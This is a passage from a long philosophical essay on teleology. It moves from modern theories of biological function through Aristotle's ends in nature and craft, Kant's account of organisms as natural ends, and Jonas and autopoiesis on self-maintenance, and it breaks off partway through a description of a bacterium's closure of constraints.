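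His answer deals well with the noise and the rocks, but not with cancer. A growing tumour causes new blood vessels to grow towards it and supply it with oxygen. The vessels' capacities are simpler than the tumour's capacity to grow and spread, and quite different in kind, so Cummins must say that the vessels have a function in the tumour. Cancer researchers might well agree. But then a function need not serve the patient, and a part can have a function without doing what it should. Tugby also objects that functions would depend on which capacity an investigator wants to explain. This is only partly right, because whether the heart contributes to circulation does not depend on an investigator's choice to study it.

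### Functions as contributions to goals

In Boorse's own theory, goals are more basic than functions. He proposed that a thing performs a function when what it is doing contributes to a goal of some goal-directed system. The heart's pumping contributes to the animal's survival, which is one of the animal's goals. The break in the hose doesn't contribute to any of the scientist's goals, so it has no function. Swampman's heart contributes to his survival from its first beat, so it has a function whatever its history.

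Boorse distinguishes performing a function from having one. If a book in a soldier's pocket stops a bullet, it performs a function on that occasion, but stopping bullets is not its function. He thinks a thing has a function if it makes the same contribution often enough, though he cannot say exactly how often. Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, a reply to Boorse, makes a similar distinction with a stuffed moose head that is functioning as a hat rack. The head is still a decoration, and holding hats is the function of the actual hat rack.

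Neander objected that this turns lucky side effects into functions. If most people came to wear glasses, holding them up would become a function of the nose, and Boorse accepted that. He would presumably have to say the same about the heart's thumping if doctors relied on it often enough to keep people alive. The contrast between pumping and thumping would then depend partly on how common stethoscopes are, which is odd. He could reply that pumping matters to every animal with a heart, while thumping matters only to patients.

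A bigger problem is what counts as a goal. Boorse drew on Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel, so he inherited their difficulty in saying which of the results a system steadily produces is its goal. Dong and Piccinini also doubt that being goal-directed is either necessary or sufficient for a system's parts to have functions. They define a function as a regular contribution by a type of trait to survival, development, reproduction or helping others, which they call the goals that populations of organisms must pursue to go on existing. So a headache that happens to send someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office does not gain the function of saving people from bombs.

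This restricts functions sensibly, but it also changes what "goal" means. Moss must survive and reproduce for there to be more moss, whether or not it steers towards anything. Goals of this sort are closer to needs. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, describe their theory as related to Boorse's, although they base function on a part's tendency to help its bearer survive. Organisational theories go further and base function on how an organism's parts maintain one another, and so the whole. Gambarotto (2023), in *Teleology and mechanism*, prefers these theories for reasons he finds in Hegel.

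### Broken hearts and faulty thermostats

Cummins has the most trouble explaining malfunction, because he holds that a part has a function only if it can perform it. A heart that cannot pump would then lack the function of pumping, so it could not malfunction by failing to pump. Dong and Piccinini describe a 2023 proposal by the philosopher Brandon Conley that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. This comparison provides a standard for malfunction, but it leaves open which systems count as similar. Conley cannot choose only systems that work properly, since that would assume the standard he is trying to explain.

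Boorse also relies on comparison. A heart functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction about as much as is typical for members of the species of the same age and sex. But an epidemic could weaken most people's hearts and make weak pumping typical. Boorse can answer by measuring what is typical over many generations, so that one bad century does not change the norm. Dong and Piccinini instead consider whether a part works at the rate its situation requires. Digestion that slows during hard exercise is not malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood.

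The intentions of makers and users complicate these accounts when they are applied to artefacts. Suppose a factory worker fits a thermostat's metal strip backwards, so that the heater comes on when the room is warm. Taken literally, Wright's formula gives this strip no function, since it cannot be there because of something it has never done. Cummins allows people to say that its function is to control the heater, if they mean only that the designer intended it to. In his own scientific sense, the strip has no such function because it lacks the capacity. Boorse can say that strips of this type regularly contribute to householders' goals and that this one fails to.

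On the selected-effects theory, the backwards strip is much like a defective heart, a faulty copy of strips that manufacturers kept making because they worked. The first thermostat is harder for the theory to explain, because its strip was not a copy of anything, and Dong and Piccinini press this objection with newly invented gadgets. Millikan replies that some functions are derived, meaning that a new device gets its function from whatever produced it, in this case the inventor's intention. Since the process that produces the device can go wrong, the device may be unable to do what it is for, and she thinks this matters a good deal.

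Use can give a thing a function even if nobody designed it. Cummins imagines a ruined building in which a block of stone fell and stuck upright in a mosaic. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so telling the time is now plausibly its function, although this function does not explain how the stone got there. Nahas argues that an artefact always gets its function from the part it plays in some agent's goal-directed activity. This fits the stone well, and Millikan's account of derived functions also involves an agent in the case of the first thermostat. Millikan can agree that the inventor's purpose gave the strip its function and still deny that the heart got its function from anyone's purpose, including the animal's.

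## How did Aristotle distinguish ends in nature from ends in craft?

Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, thought that a heart has a purpose, just as a house does. He took craft as his model because the steps of a craft and their purposes are easy to see. But nobody designs or builds living things, so he then had to explain how they differ from houses.

### The four causes of a statue

In the *Physics*, Aristotle holds that people do not know a thing until they have grasped why it is so, and he distinguishes four kinds of answer. Translators call these answers "causes", although the modern word usually covers only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains them with a bronze statue. The material cause is the bronze, which the statue is made of. The formal cause is the statue's shape. The efficient cause, the source of the change, is the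 art of casting bronze. The final cause is the finished statue, the purpose for which someone makes a model, prepares a mould and melts the metal.

Aristotle names the art of bronze-casting, rather than the sculptor, as the efficient cause of a statue because she produces it by knowing how to cast bronze. Other true descriptions of her, such as whose daughter she is, don't explain the statue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy further concludes that Aristotle can use art as a model for nature without supposing that nature wants or believes anything, because the art determines which steps turn bronze into a statue, whatever the sculptor wants or believes.

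Aristotle held that two things can cause each other in different ways. Exercise produces fitness, and fitness is the purpose of exercise. In living things, the form, the source of the change and the end are often the same in kind. Unlike a statue, which does not come from another statue, a child begins to develop because of a parent who already has the human form, and it goes on developing until it has that form too.

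Aristotle also holds that the last stage of a process counts as an end only if it is what is best. He therefore calls it absurd for a poet to say of someone who died that he now had the end for which he was born. He could also deny that a clock that runs down at midnight has stopping as its end, a case that was a problem for the definition of purpose that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave in 1943. But his condition requires us to know what is good for a thing, which is much easier to know for a frog than for a storm.

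### Where the source of change lies

Aristotle says that things that exist by nature have a source of movement and rest in themselves. By movement he means growth and changes of quality as well as changes of place. He includes animals, plants and the simple bodies earth, air, fire and water. A bed, as a bed, has no such source. If someone pushes it off a cart, it falls because it is made of wood, as any other piece of wood would. A marble in a bowl also rolls down because of what it is made of.

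The sophist Antiphon argued that the real nature of a thing is its material, and that its arrangement is incidental. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, he said, the shoot would be wood and not another bed. Aristotle accepts this observation but points out that human beings do come from human beings. If what a thing reproduces shows its nature, then the nature of a human being is the human form.

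The distinction is harder to apply to machines, because a thermostat seems to start and stop on its own. Aristotle could reply that the metal strip inside it bends as the same metals would anywhere, and that people designed and built the arrangement that uses this bending to hold a room at 20 degrees. An AI system would be an artefact for the same reason. But this reply is about how such things come to exist, and it leaves open whether something people built could later have its own source of change.

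A doctor who heals himself raises a similar difficulty, since the source of the cure is in the patient. Aristotle answers that this is a coincidence. The man can cure because he is a doctor, and he only happens to be the patient as well; most patients are not doctors. There is no such coincidence when a tree grows new bark over a wound, because trees heal this way simply as trees.

### Why an end needs no deliberation

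Aristotle calls it absurd to think that nothing can have a purpose unless someone has thought about it, because "art does not deliberate." A person who can spell puts the letters of a word in order for the sake of the word, without working out which comes next. Aristotle adds that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. He then returns to the doctor who heals himself and says that nature is like that. This time his point is that the art and the body it works on are in one place, and he leaves aside that in the doctor's case this is a coincidence.

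Shipbuilders do deliberate when a customer wants an unusual hull. Aristotle can say that they have to think because their art does not yet include a settled way to do the job. But people also acquire an art by thinking, or learn it from others who did, so the practised speller's purpose may still depend on somebody's earlier thought. The argument shows that a step can have a purpose without deliberation at the time, but not that there could be ends where nobody had ever deliberated.

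Aristotle uses animals and plants to argue that nature can have ends without deliberation. Spiders make webs and swallows make nests so well that people wonder whether they use intelligence or something else, but Aristotle is sure that they do not deliberate. He then turns to plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. Each example is a little further from human craft than the one before, and he sees no point at which purpose stops. However, someone who saw only growth in the roots could follow the same series in reverse and conclude that webs and nests have no purpose either.

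### The argument about teeth

Aristotle sets out his opponents' case with the example of rain, which falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water. The corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall in order to feed it, any more than it falls in order to spoil a crop on the threshing floor. Perhaps, they argue, the front teeth likewise come up sharp and the back ones broad because of how the materials behave, and this happens to work well for biting and grinding. Animals whose parts happened to suit them would then have survived and the others died out, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles said his oxen with human faces did.

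Aristotle's reply has four steps.

1. Teeth and other natural things come about in the same way always or for the most part.
2. Nothing that comes about by coincidence does so always or for the most part. People call frequent rain a coincidence in a Greek summer, but not in winter.
3. Things come about either by coincidence or for an end.
4. Therefore teeth come about for an end.

His opponents agree that teeth are natural, so he concludes that there are ends in nature.

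The third step is the weakest, because it seems to overlook things that happen regularly but serve no end. Aristotle himself says elsewhere that a lunar eclipse has no final cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although the moon loses its light whenever the earth comes between it and the sun. Winter rain is also regular, so by this argument it should fall for an end, but Aristotle's opponents used rain as their example of something that does not. The historian of philosophy David Furley argued in 1985 that Aristotle did think winter rain has a purpose, though other scholars dispute that reading.

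The step is more plausible if it covers only results that are good for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the argument roughly this way. The opponents have to explain why animals regularly grow the teeth they need, and calling the fit a coincidence does not explain its regularity. On this reading, the argument supports final causes as the best explanation of a fact that the opponents leave unexplained, but it does not prove that they exist.

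Empedocles could explain why badly built animals died, but not why the survivors' young grew the same teeth as their parents. Aristotle objected that, on Empedocles' view, any seed could have produced anything. Aristotle's own appeal to ends was the best explanation available at the time, but biologists can now explain both the regularity and the usefulness of teeth by inheritance and natural selection. Selected-effects theorists can still agree with Aristotle that teeth are for chewing, while rejecting his reason for thinking so.

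Aristotle also uses mistakes to argue that natural processes have ends. A doctor who pours out the wrong dose was trying to cure someone, and he thinks a deformed animal likewise results from a failed attempt. The comparison adds little support to his view, because calling the deformity a failure already assumes that the process was for something.

### Why a saw must be of iron

Materials still matter when a thing is explained by its end. In the next chapter of the *Physics*, Aristotle imagines someone who explains a wall by saying that heavy stones naturally sink to the bottom and light timber settles on top. He agrees that there would be no wall without heavy stones, but says that the wall is there to shelter and protect things. Similarly, a saw has to be made of iron because it is for cutting, and softer teeth would not cut. The iron is necessary on the hypothesis that there is to be a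 saw, but it did not have to become one, since the same lump could have been made into a ploughshare.

Commentators call this hypothetical necessity. Aristotle compares it with geometry, where reasoning starts from what comes first. Given what a straight line is, the angles of a triangle must equal two right angles. In craft and in nature, reasoning starts from what comes last, the end to be achieved. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks or stones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that not every "if" statement of this kind expresses hypothetical necessity. If today is Monday, tomorrow must be Tuesday, but Monday is not a means of obtaining Tuesday.

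The saw is a slightly weaker example now than it was in Aristotle's time. Cutting requires hardness, and manufacturers now also sell saws with diamond on the blade. An end can therefore determine what a material has to do and still leave a choice of materials.

Aristotle applies the same reasoning to embryos in the first book of his *Parts of Animals*. Empedocles had said that the human spine consists of separate vertebrae because the foetus twists in the womb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aristotle objects that the foetus must already have the power to twist, which Empedocles does not explain, and that a fully developed human being started the process. To explain why the spine forms as it does, we have to look at what it does in the life of such a being, just as we have to mention the house to explain why builders put the beams where they do. A modern embryologist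 can describe how vertebrae form without mentioning adult life, but will probably explain why embryos form vertebrae and not one rigid rod by saying that animals need to bend.

### Building a house and seeing a tree

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes a movement (*kinesis*), such as building, from an *energeia* (translated as "actuality" or "activity"), such as seeing. A movement is incomplete because it aims at something that is not there yet. Builders do not have a finished house until they stop building, and a person who is losing weight is not yet thin. In an *energeia*, which is complete, the end is already present.

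Aristotle separates activities from movements by asking whether someone can be doing a thing and have done it at the same time. Modern scholars call this the tense test. In *Are Aristotle's energeiai states or events?*, Jansen states more exactly that an activity is complete if anyone engaged in it has already done it. It is a movement if anyone going from A to B during a certain time has not, during that time, already gone from A to B.

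Builders who are still building a house have not yet built it. Aristotle says that once the house exists it is no longer buildable, so the work of building it can continue only while its end has not been reached. By contrast, someone who looks at a tree for a minute has already seen it after a second and is still seeing it. The remaining time adds nothing that her seeing lacked. Aristotle puts living well and being happy in the same class as seeing.

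Whether a musician has already done what she is doing depends on how we describe it. A violinist halfway through a sonata has already played the violin but has not yet played the sonata. The notes she has played are part of her end, like the opening note of the singer's melody, although that end is not yet complete.

J. L. Ackrill, an Oxford philosopher, thought in 1965 that cases like this reveal a serious confusion in Aristotle. The *Metaphysics* lists walking as a movement, yet someone who is walking has already walked. The test gives Aristotle's answer only if we add a destination. If Jones is walking from Athens to Thebes, he has not yet walked from Athens to Thebes. But Jones is taking only one walk, which seems complete under one description and incomplete under another. We might then learn something about verbs from the test, but very little about how ends relate to means.

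Jansen replies that Aristotle was classifying events, not verbs. Aristotle counts pleasure as a complete activity, even though the Greek verb for enjoying has no perfect tense and so a purely grammatical test could not apply to it. A walk goes from one place to another even if the sentence about it mentions neither, so it is incomplete until it ends. Other critics of Ackrill give similar replies. Terry Penner looks beneath the surface grammar, and Michael-Thomas Liske turns to Aristotle's theory of knowledge.

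Jansen's reply works for walking, but it implies that playing the violin should also be a movement, even when the player is only improvising, because any real performance starts on one note and stops on another. Another test from Aristotle, which Jansen also discusses, supports this. People can make a movement quickly or slowly, but they cannot enjoy something quickly. A violinist can play a sonata too fast, but her enjoyment of it has no speed, even if it lasts as long as the playing. Perhaps she is doing two things at once, and only the enjoyment is complete throughout.

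It is also uncertain how central this distinction was to Aristotle's thought. In *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, Myles Burnyeat argues that the passage that draws it does not fit the plan of its book of the *Metaphysics*.

### Making and acting

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with examples of ends, such as health in medicine, a ship in shipbuilding and victory in generalship. In the sixth book he distinguishes making (*poiesis*), which has an end other than itself, from acting (*praxis*), in which acting well is itself the end. A potter works for the sake of the pot he makes. A woman who returns a lost purse because it is right to do so achieves her end by returning it, even if the owner loses it again the next day.

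Acting is sometimes a movement rather than a complete activity. Returning the purse may involve a twenty-minute walk, and after ten minutes the woman is returning it but has not yet returned it. By the tense test this is a movement, although she is not producing anything. An end can therefore consist in the doing itself and still be unfinished for most of the time it takes.

Scholars disagree about whether making and acting are two separate kinds of doing or two aspects of what people do. The example of the cook's omelette supports the second view. If she cooks it for a sick neighbour, she is both making an omelette and doing something kind. If she burns the eggs, she fails at the making, but cooking for her neighbour may still have been a good thing to do. Treating one activity as both making and acting is less of a problem here than it was with walking, because we can judge the omelette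 and the kindness separately.

Müller (2018), in *Practical and Productive Thinking in Aristotle*, argues that practical thinking and action cannot be separated from the agent, whereas productive thinking and production can. A shipbuilder can work from someone else's plans and the ship may be just as good. But a man who pays a stranger to visit his mother in hospital has not visited her himself.

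### Between nature and craft

Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology*, argues that Aristotle's contrast between nature and craft leaves room for ends that are neither fully a thing's own nor entirely from outside it. Scholars who call his natural ends "intrinsic" may mean that each kind of thing has its own end, that reaching the end is valuable in itself, that the thing itself benefits, or that the cause of the change lies within it. All four are true of a frog's development. The tadpole grows into the kind of thing that frogs are, the frog benefits, and nothing outside has to direct the growth.

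Lauzon's main opponent is Monte Johnson, whose *Aristotle on Teleology* appeared in 2005. Lauzon objects to the narrow view that a thing must either fulfil its own nature or be put to an artificial and arbitrary use by something else. Lauzon thinks Johnson's version of this view gives matter too small a role and is too strict about who can benefit from a change. Lauzon holds that a living thing's fulfilment of its own nature is the central case of having an end, but not the only one.

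Several of Aristotle's examples fit this better than they fit a strict division. He says that a spider makes its web both by nature and for an end, though the web is not part of the spider and gains nothing from catching flies. Medicine is another case, since he holds that art partly completes what nature cannot finish. When a doctor sets a broken leg, her art is part of the cause of the patient's recovery, and it lies outside him. But the resulting health is his own good, and his body was already tending towards it as the bone began to knit.

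## Why did Kant deny that an organism is a machine?

Immanuel Kant held that a tree is more than a machine because its parts produce one another, and that people cannot understand a tree without treating it as an end. Yet his definition makes an end depend on someone's concept of it. That seems to rule out Aristotle's view that roots grow downwards for the sake of nourishment although nobody planned it. Kant tried to reconcile these claims in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790, translated by Paul Guyer and Eric Matthews in 2000).

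### Ends and concepts

Kant defines an end as the object of a concept, insofar as we regard the concept as the cause of the object. Beisbart (2009), in *Kant's Characterization of Natural Ends*, argues that this is a first attempt, which Kant soon refines. When Peter carves a flute, for example, his will and the movements of his arms produce it, and his idea of the flute determines what they do. The concept here is the idea in Peter's mind, not the general notion of a flute.

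Kant's example is a house that someone builds to rent out. The house brings in rent, and the thought of that rent led the owner to build it. The thought came before the house and the rent itself came after, so nothing acts backwards in time, even though the rent seems to be both a cause and an effect of the house. For this reason, Kant suggests that we might call final causes "ideal" and ordinary ones "real".

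Kant then loosens the definition a little. We may call a thing purposive without supposing that anyone intended it, as long as we can explain how it is possible only by imagining a will that arranged it. Much of what he later says about organisms depends on this difference between having to imagine a will and knowing that there was one.

### Why usefulness is not enough

When the ancient sea withdrew from northern Europe, it left wide stretches of sand, on which pine trees grow well. Kant asks whether the sand was there for the sake of the pines. We could say so only if the pines were themselves an end of nature, and we cannot find that out by looking at them. He calls the usefulness of one thing to another relative or external purposiveness. It often depends on which living things we consider. A river that deposits silt along a coast makes new land for plants but takes that space from fish.

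Kant sees no reason why anyone had to live in the Arctic, even though it seems well arranged for the people who do. Snow protects the seeds from frost, reindeer pull sledges, and the sea brings driftwood for houses and animals whose fat heats the houses. He suspects that only quarrels with other people drove the inhabitants so far north. Kreines (2020), in *Hegel*, a chapter on Hegel's response to Kant, adds that if the sea animals became better at escaping, they would not be malfunctioning. A heart that stops pumping, by contrast, is malfunctioning.

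In the appendix to his book, the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, Kant points out that nobody regards soil and water as means to piling up mountains. We can regard them as means only when they benefit an organism, because only an organism has a form that already makes us think of an end. This feature is called inner purposiveness. A blade of grass has it whether or not a cow ever eats the grass, but having it does not show that the world needed grass.

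### A hexagon and a tree

Suppose someone finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a country that looks uninhabited. Wind, waves or animals' feet could have made it only by an extraordinary coincidence, so the finder concludes that a person with the concept of a hexagon drew it. The hexagon is an end, but it is a product of art. A natural end must also be a product of nature, and Kant provisionally describes it as "cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which produces itself in three ways.

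A tree produces another tree of the same species, so the species keeps itself in existence. This is the loosest of the three senses, since the parent and the seedling are different trees.

A tree also produces itself as an individual by growing. A salt crystal grows by adding salt already in the water around it, whereas a tree first converts what it absorbs into material of its own kind. Kant thinks no human art can come close to rebuilding a plant from the elements that people can break it down into.

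The parts of a tree also maintain each other. If a gardener grafts a bud from one tree onto another, the bud grows into a branch of its own kind, so Kant says we could regard every twig as a separate tree living off the rest. But the rest of the tree also depends on its leaves, and will die if it repeatedly loses them. Kant mentions only in passing that organisms can make up for injured or missing parts, although he counts this among their most wonderful properties.

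### The two conditions and the watch

Kant turns the description into two conditions on a natural end.

1. Its parts, in their existence and their form, are possible only through their relation to the whole.
2. Its parts form a whole by being cause and effect of one another's form.

Kreines restates the first condition as a requirement that the parts be present because of their roles in the whole. It is not enough that they happen to fit together or benefit each other, as the sand benefits the pines. In his version, the second condition is that the whole must have its form because of its parts, not because of something outside it, such as a designer.

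A watch meets the first condition because each wheel is there for what it contributes to showing the time. But although one wheel moves another, it does not make it. A watch cannot produce other watches, replace a missing wheel or repair itself. A watchmaker with an idea of the whole produced it, and he is not part of the watch. A thermostat also fails by this standard, even though it corrects the temperature of a room, because nothing inside it can make a new metal strip if the old one cracks.

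Kant says that a machine has only motive power, the power to pass on movement, whereas an organism also has formative power. An organism gives its own organisation to matter that lacked it, as a tree does when it makes wood out of water and air. He concludes that an organism is not a *mere* machine. He can agree with physiologists that the heart works as a pump, because his point is that a manufactured pump, unlike a heart, does not grow from the blood it moves.

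Kant separates organisms from machines because he requires that the parts of a natural end produce one another and that its form not come from the concepts of a rational being outside it. A watch meets neither condition, but the two do not have to go together. A machine that cut new gears for itself from steel bars whenever the old ones wore out would meet the first to some extent, but Kant would still call it a work of art because an engineer planned it. Modern organisational theories of life build mainly on the first condition.

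### Everything is both end and means

Kant derives a principle from the two conditions. In an organised product of nature, everything is both an end and a means, as the leaves and the trunk of a tree are to each other.

Means and end are joined more closely here than in any of the earlier examples. A leaf is part of the tree, helps to produce it and is produced by it. Even in a melody, the opening note does not produce the notes that follow, and they do not keep it in existence. Kant thought that a political community could come close to an organism in this respect. In a footnote he mentions a great people that had recently transformed itself into a state and often used the word "organisation" for its institutions. He says that each member of such a whole should be an end as well as a means.

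Kant also concludes that nothing in an organism is in vain. Anatomists rely on this principle when they ask what an unfamiliar part is for, and he thinks they could not study animals without it. He allows that mechanical laws might account for skin, hair or bones taken by themselves, but whatever brings the right material to the right place and shapes it there must still be judged by its purpose.

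The principle that every part of an organism has a purpose is a sensible rule for research, since an anatomist who gives up too early will miss functions that are hard to find. But it is doubtful as a claim about organisms. One stretch of mouse DNA, for example, spreads by disabling rival sperm and does nothing for the mouse. Kant worried that if biologists admitted any exceptions, they could never be sure which other parts were purposeless too. That difficulty is real, but it doesn't show that there are no exceptions.

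### How can something natural be an end?

The idea of a natural end seems contradictory. Kant defines an end as something that comes from a concept, which suggests design, while calling a thing natural suggests that nobody designed it. Beisbart credits the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg with pressing this problem. Her solution is that when we judge a thing to be a natural end, we hold it to standards of its own, as we do when we call a plant unhealthy, without supposing that anyone designed it to meet them.

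Kant considers two ways of putting the purpose inside nature and rejects both. The first is that matter itself is alive, which he thinks contradicts what matter is. The second is that a soul shapes the body. But if the soul uses matter that is already organised, it doesn't explain the organisation, and if it builds the body from scratch, it acts as a craftsman, so the body is no longer a product of nature. He concludes that the organisation of nature is, strictly speaking, unlike any kind of causality we know.

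Beisbart resolves the contradiction by analysing what a person does when she judges something to be a natural end. She believes that its parts cause the whole, and she commits herself to studying it from the top down, as if someone had made the parts with the whole in mind. The belief and the commitment are compatible, because committing to study a thing in a certain way does not assert that anybody designed it. So the judgement that a tree is a natural end does not simply report a fact about the tree, although the judgement is appropriate only for objects with a certain kind of structure.

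This agrees with Kant's view that the concept of a natural end is regulative, not constitutive. A constitutive concept describes what an object is like, while a regulative one guides how we investigate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains a related contrast between two uses of judgement. In the determining use, we apply a concept we already have to a particular case. In the reflecting use, we start with the particular case and look for a concept to fit it. Judgements about natural ends are of the reflecting kind. An anatomist who finds a flap of tissue in a vein asks what it is for, which leads her to test which way blood can flow past it. The result of the test doesn't depend on whether nature has ends.

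### The argument from human understanding

Kant argues in sections 75 to 77 of the book (which other translators call the *Critique of Judgment*) that people cannot avoid thinking of organisms in this way because of how the human mind works.

Human understanding is discursive: it works with general concepts and depends on experience for the particular cases. The concept of a leaf does not determine how many leaves a tree has or how they are arranged. Our general concepts and laws would allow the parts of a tree to combine in countless other ways, so it looks like luck that they combined in a way that keeps the tree alive.

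When we explain a material whole, we start from its parts and treat the whole as the joint effect of their forces. In an organism, such as a tree, the parts seem to depend on the whole. We can make sense of this only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first and determined the parts, because the whole tree does not exist until its parts do. Kant defines an end as a thing that comes about through an idea of it, so we have to think of the tree as if someone had intended it.

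Kant then asks us to conceive of a mind unlike ours, with an intuitive understanding that grasps the whole directly and goes from there to the parts. Space gives a faint idea of this, because we can mark out a region only in relation to the whole of space, though space does not cause anything. Such a mind would not see the arrangement of a tree's parts as luck, and would not need a purpose to explain it. Kant claims only that the idea of this mind contains no contradiction, not that the mind exists. That is enough to allow that our need to think of purposes may come from our own understanding rather than from the tree itself.

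Kant therefore holds that we cannot hope for another Newton who will explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention has ordered. But we also cannot rule out a hidden mechanism in nature sufficient to produce it. For the same reason, the existence of organisms does not prove that God exists. It shows only that we cannot make sense of them without thinking of an intelligent cause.

Kreines reads the two conditions as real requirements on the world, and thinks we can never know that anything meets both. A tree does not exist before its parts, so only evidence of a designer could convince us that the parts are there for the sake of the whole, and then the tree would be an artefact. If we learn instead that the tree has its form because of the matter in it, which Kant thinks has no aims, we lose our reason to say that the parts are there for the whole. Something beyond all possible experience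 might satisfy both conditions, but we could not know it. Kreines therefore takes the judgement to concern a fact we cannot know, whereas Beisbart thinks it partly expresses a commitment. Kreines's reading better explains why Kant brings in a hidden ground of nature, while Beisbart's better explains why biologists can work without knowing anything about that ground.

The weakest step in Kant's argument is the claim that only an idea of the whole could come before the parts, because earlier wholes of the same kind can also come before them. Selected-effects theorists would say that a tree has leaves because leaves kept its ancestors alive, which doesn't require anyone to have had an idea of a tree. Kant could have made this reply himself, since the first way his tree produces itself is by producing another tree of the same species. He also discusses the possibility that all living things descend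 from a common ancestor, which he calls "a daring adventure of reason" but not an absurd one. He objects that the ancestor must itself have been organised in a way that could give rise to all the others, so the theory only postpones the explanation. This is a fair point about the first organisms, because natural selection needs things that already reproduce. It is a much weaker reason to think that nobody could explain how later organisms came to have eyes or leaves.

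### If biologists need the concept, is it true?

Physicists believe in electrons partly because their theories do not work without them. If biologists cannot do without natural ends, they seem to have a similar reason to believe that organisms really are natural ends. Kant makes this objection harder to answer by saying that anatomists can no more give up the principle that nothing in an organism is in vain than the principle that nothing happens by chance. He takes the second principle to be true of everything we experience.

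A Kantian can reply that the two principles are indispensable for different things. Kant argues that we would have no experience at all without causes, whereas without purposes we would lose only a guide to observing one kind of object. An editor who assumes that every page of a proof contains a mistake will find more mistakes, but her success does not show that every page contains one. Kant also denies that purposes explain anything. If we notice that a thing has a purposive form and then say that a cause with a purpose produced it, our explanation is circular.

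The comparison with the editor fits only part of what Kant says. She can describe a page without her assumption, but he holds that we cannot even think of a thing as organised without thinking of it as intended. If that were so, purposes would already be part of the description of what biologists study, and it would be harder to treat them as a mere aid to discovery. Kant could still reply that a mind unlike ours might not need them. But he accepts that causality, too, applies only to things as they appear to us, and he still counts it as true of those things. Hegel accepted Kant's account of what a natural end would be but rejected the limit on our knowledge of it.

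Biologists may also need fewer assumptions than Kant supposed to say what an organ is for. If selected-effects theorists are right, hearts are literally for pumping, even though no idea of the whole animal had to come before its parts.

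## Do organisms have ends of their own because they maintain themselves?

Natural selection may explain what a heart is for without showing that the animal has any end of its own. Since the 1950s, some philosophers and biologists have looked for such an end in the way an organism keeps itself alive. They build on Kant's requirement that the parts of a natural end produce one another. Unlike Kant, most of them think we can know that organisms really have purposes.

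### Jonas on metabolism

Hans Jonas, who denied that a torpedo has a purpose of its own, thought that every organism has one because of its metabolism. By metabolism he meant the chemical activity by which an organism takes in matter, turns it into parts of itself and gets rid of waste. An organism lasts only by replacing its matter, unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) quotes Jonas's remark that an organism would have ceased to live if it ever became the same as the sum of its matter.

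Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement. An organism exists because of what it does, whereas a thermostat exists even when it does nothing. An organism also depends on supplies that it may fail to get, so it can always die. According to Jonas, this gives even the simplest organism a stake in its own survival, and with it a point of view from which some things are good and others bad.

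If he is right, means and end are very closely joined in an organism, because it metabolises in order to go on living, and living consists largely in metabolising. So by Aristotle's tense test, living is more like seeing than like building a house, because an animal that is living has already lived but has not finished living.

Dormant organisms are a difficult case for Jonas. Some bacteria form spores that can survive for years with hardly any metabolism and then revive. He could reply that a spore is organised to resume its activity, but that would mean an organism can keep its stake in life while doing almost nothing to stay alive.

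Jonas also thought we can know that other organisms have purposes because we feel our own effort to go on living, and so can recognise the same effort in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. In his words, "life can only be known by life". This argument is less convincing than the one from metabolism. A hungry woman knows from experience that she wants food, but she can't tell from this whether a bacterium wants anything.

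### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly how a cell makes itself. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which keep regenerating the network and make the system a distinct unit. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds the reacting molecules together.

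Maturana and Varela at first denied that maintaining itself gave the cell a purpose. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, quote their 1980 statement that "purposes or aims are not features of the organisation". They thought that purposes belong to an observer's description. A biologist may say that the cell makes a membrane to hold itself together, but the reactions would happen in the same way if nobody described them.

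Varela later changed his mind. He and Andreas Weber argued that a cell, by producing itself, also distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and that things in those surroundings can then help or hinder it. Sucrose becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to maintain itself. They therefore attribute to the cell the two related purposes of maintaining its own identity and, in doing so, giving significance to what it meets. They think Kant was wrong to say that nobody could explain a blade of grass, but they credit the explanation to biologists and philosophers together rather than to Darwin.

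The definition of autopoiesis had hardly changed since 1980, but Weber and Varela added Jonas's claim that a thing that makes itself is concerned with its own existence. Barrett asks whether their argument restores genuine purpose to biology or only explains in a more sophisticated way why organisms seem to have purposes. The doubt is reasonable, because a biochemist could accept everything Weber and Varela say about membranes and metabolism and still think that observers attribute this concern to the organism.

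### How a cell makes what it needs

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory of autopoiesis does not explain clearly enough what kind of circle a cell forms. Water also goes round in a circle, from the sea to the clouds, to rain, to rivers and back to the sea. To separate the two cases, they distinguish processes, which change or use up materials, from constraints, which affect a process but come through it unchanged. They write a process in which *A* becomes *B* under a constraint *C* as

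$$A \xrightarrow{\;C\;} B \quad (\tau),$$

where τ is the time scale of the process. *C* is a constraint if the process would go differently without it and if the features of *C* that make the difference are the same afterwards. An enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, meets both conditions. It changes briefly when it binds to the reacting molecules, but it has its original form again when the reaction is over. Over hours or days it breaks down, so something has to replace it.

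In a bacterium that lives on sugar, the circle runs roughly as follows.

1. The membrane lets in sugar and keeps the cell's other molecules from drifting away.
2. Enzymes break down the sugar, which provides energy and building materials.
3. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, use these materials to make new enzymes. They follow instructions that other enzymes have copied from the cell's DNA.
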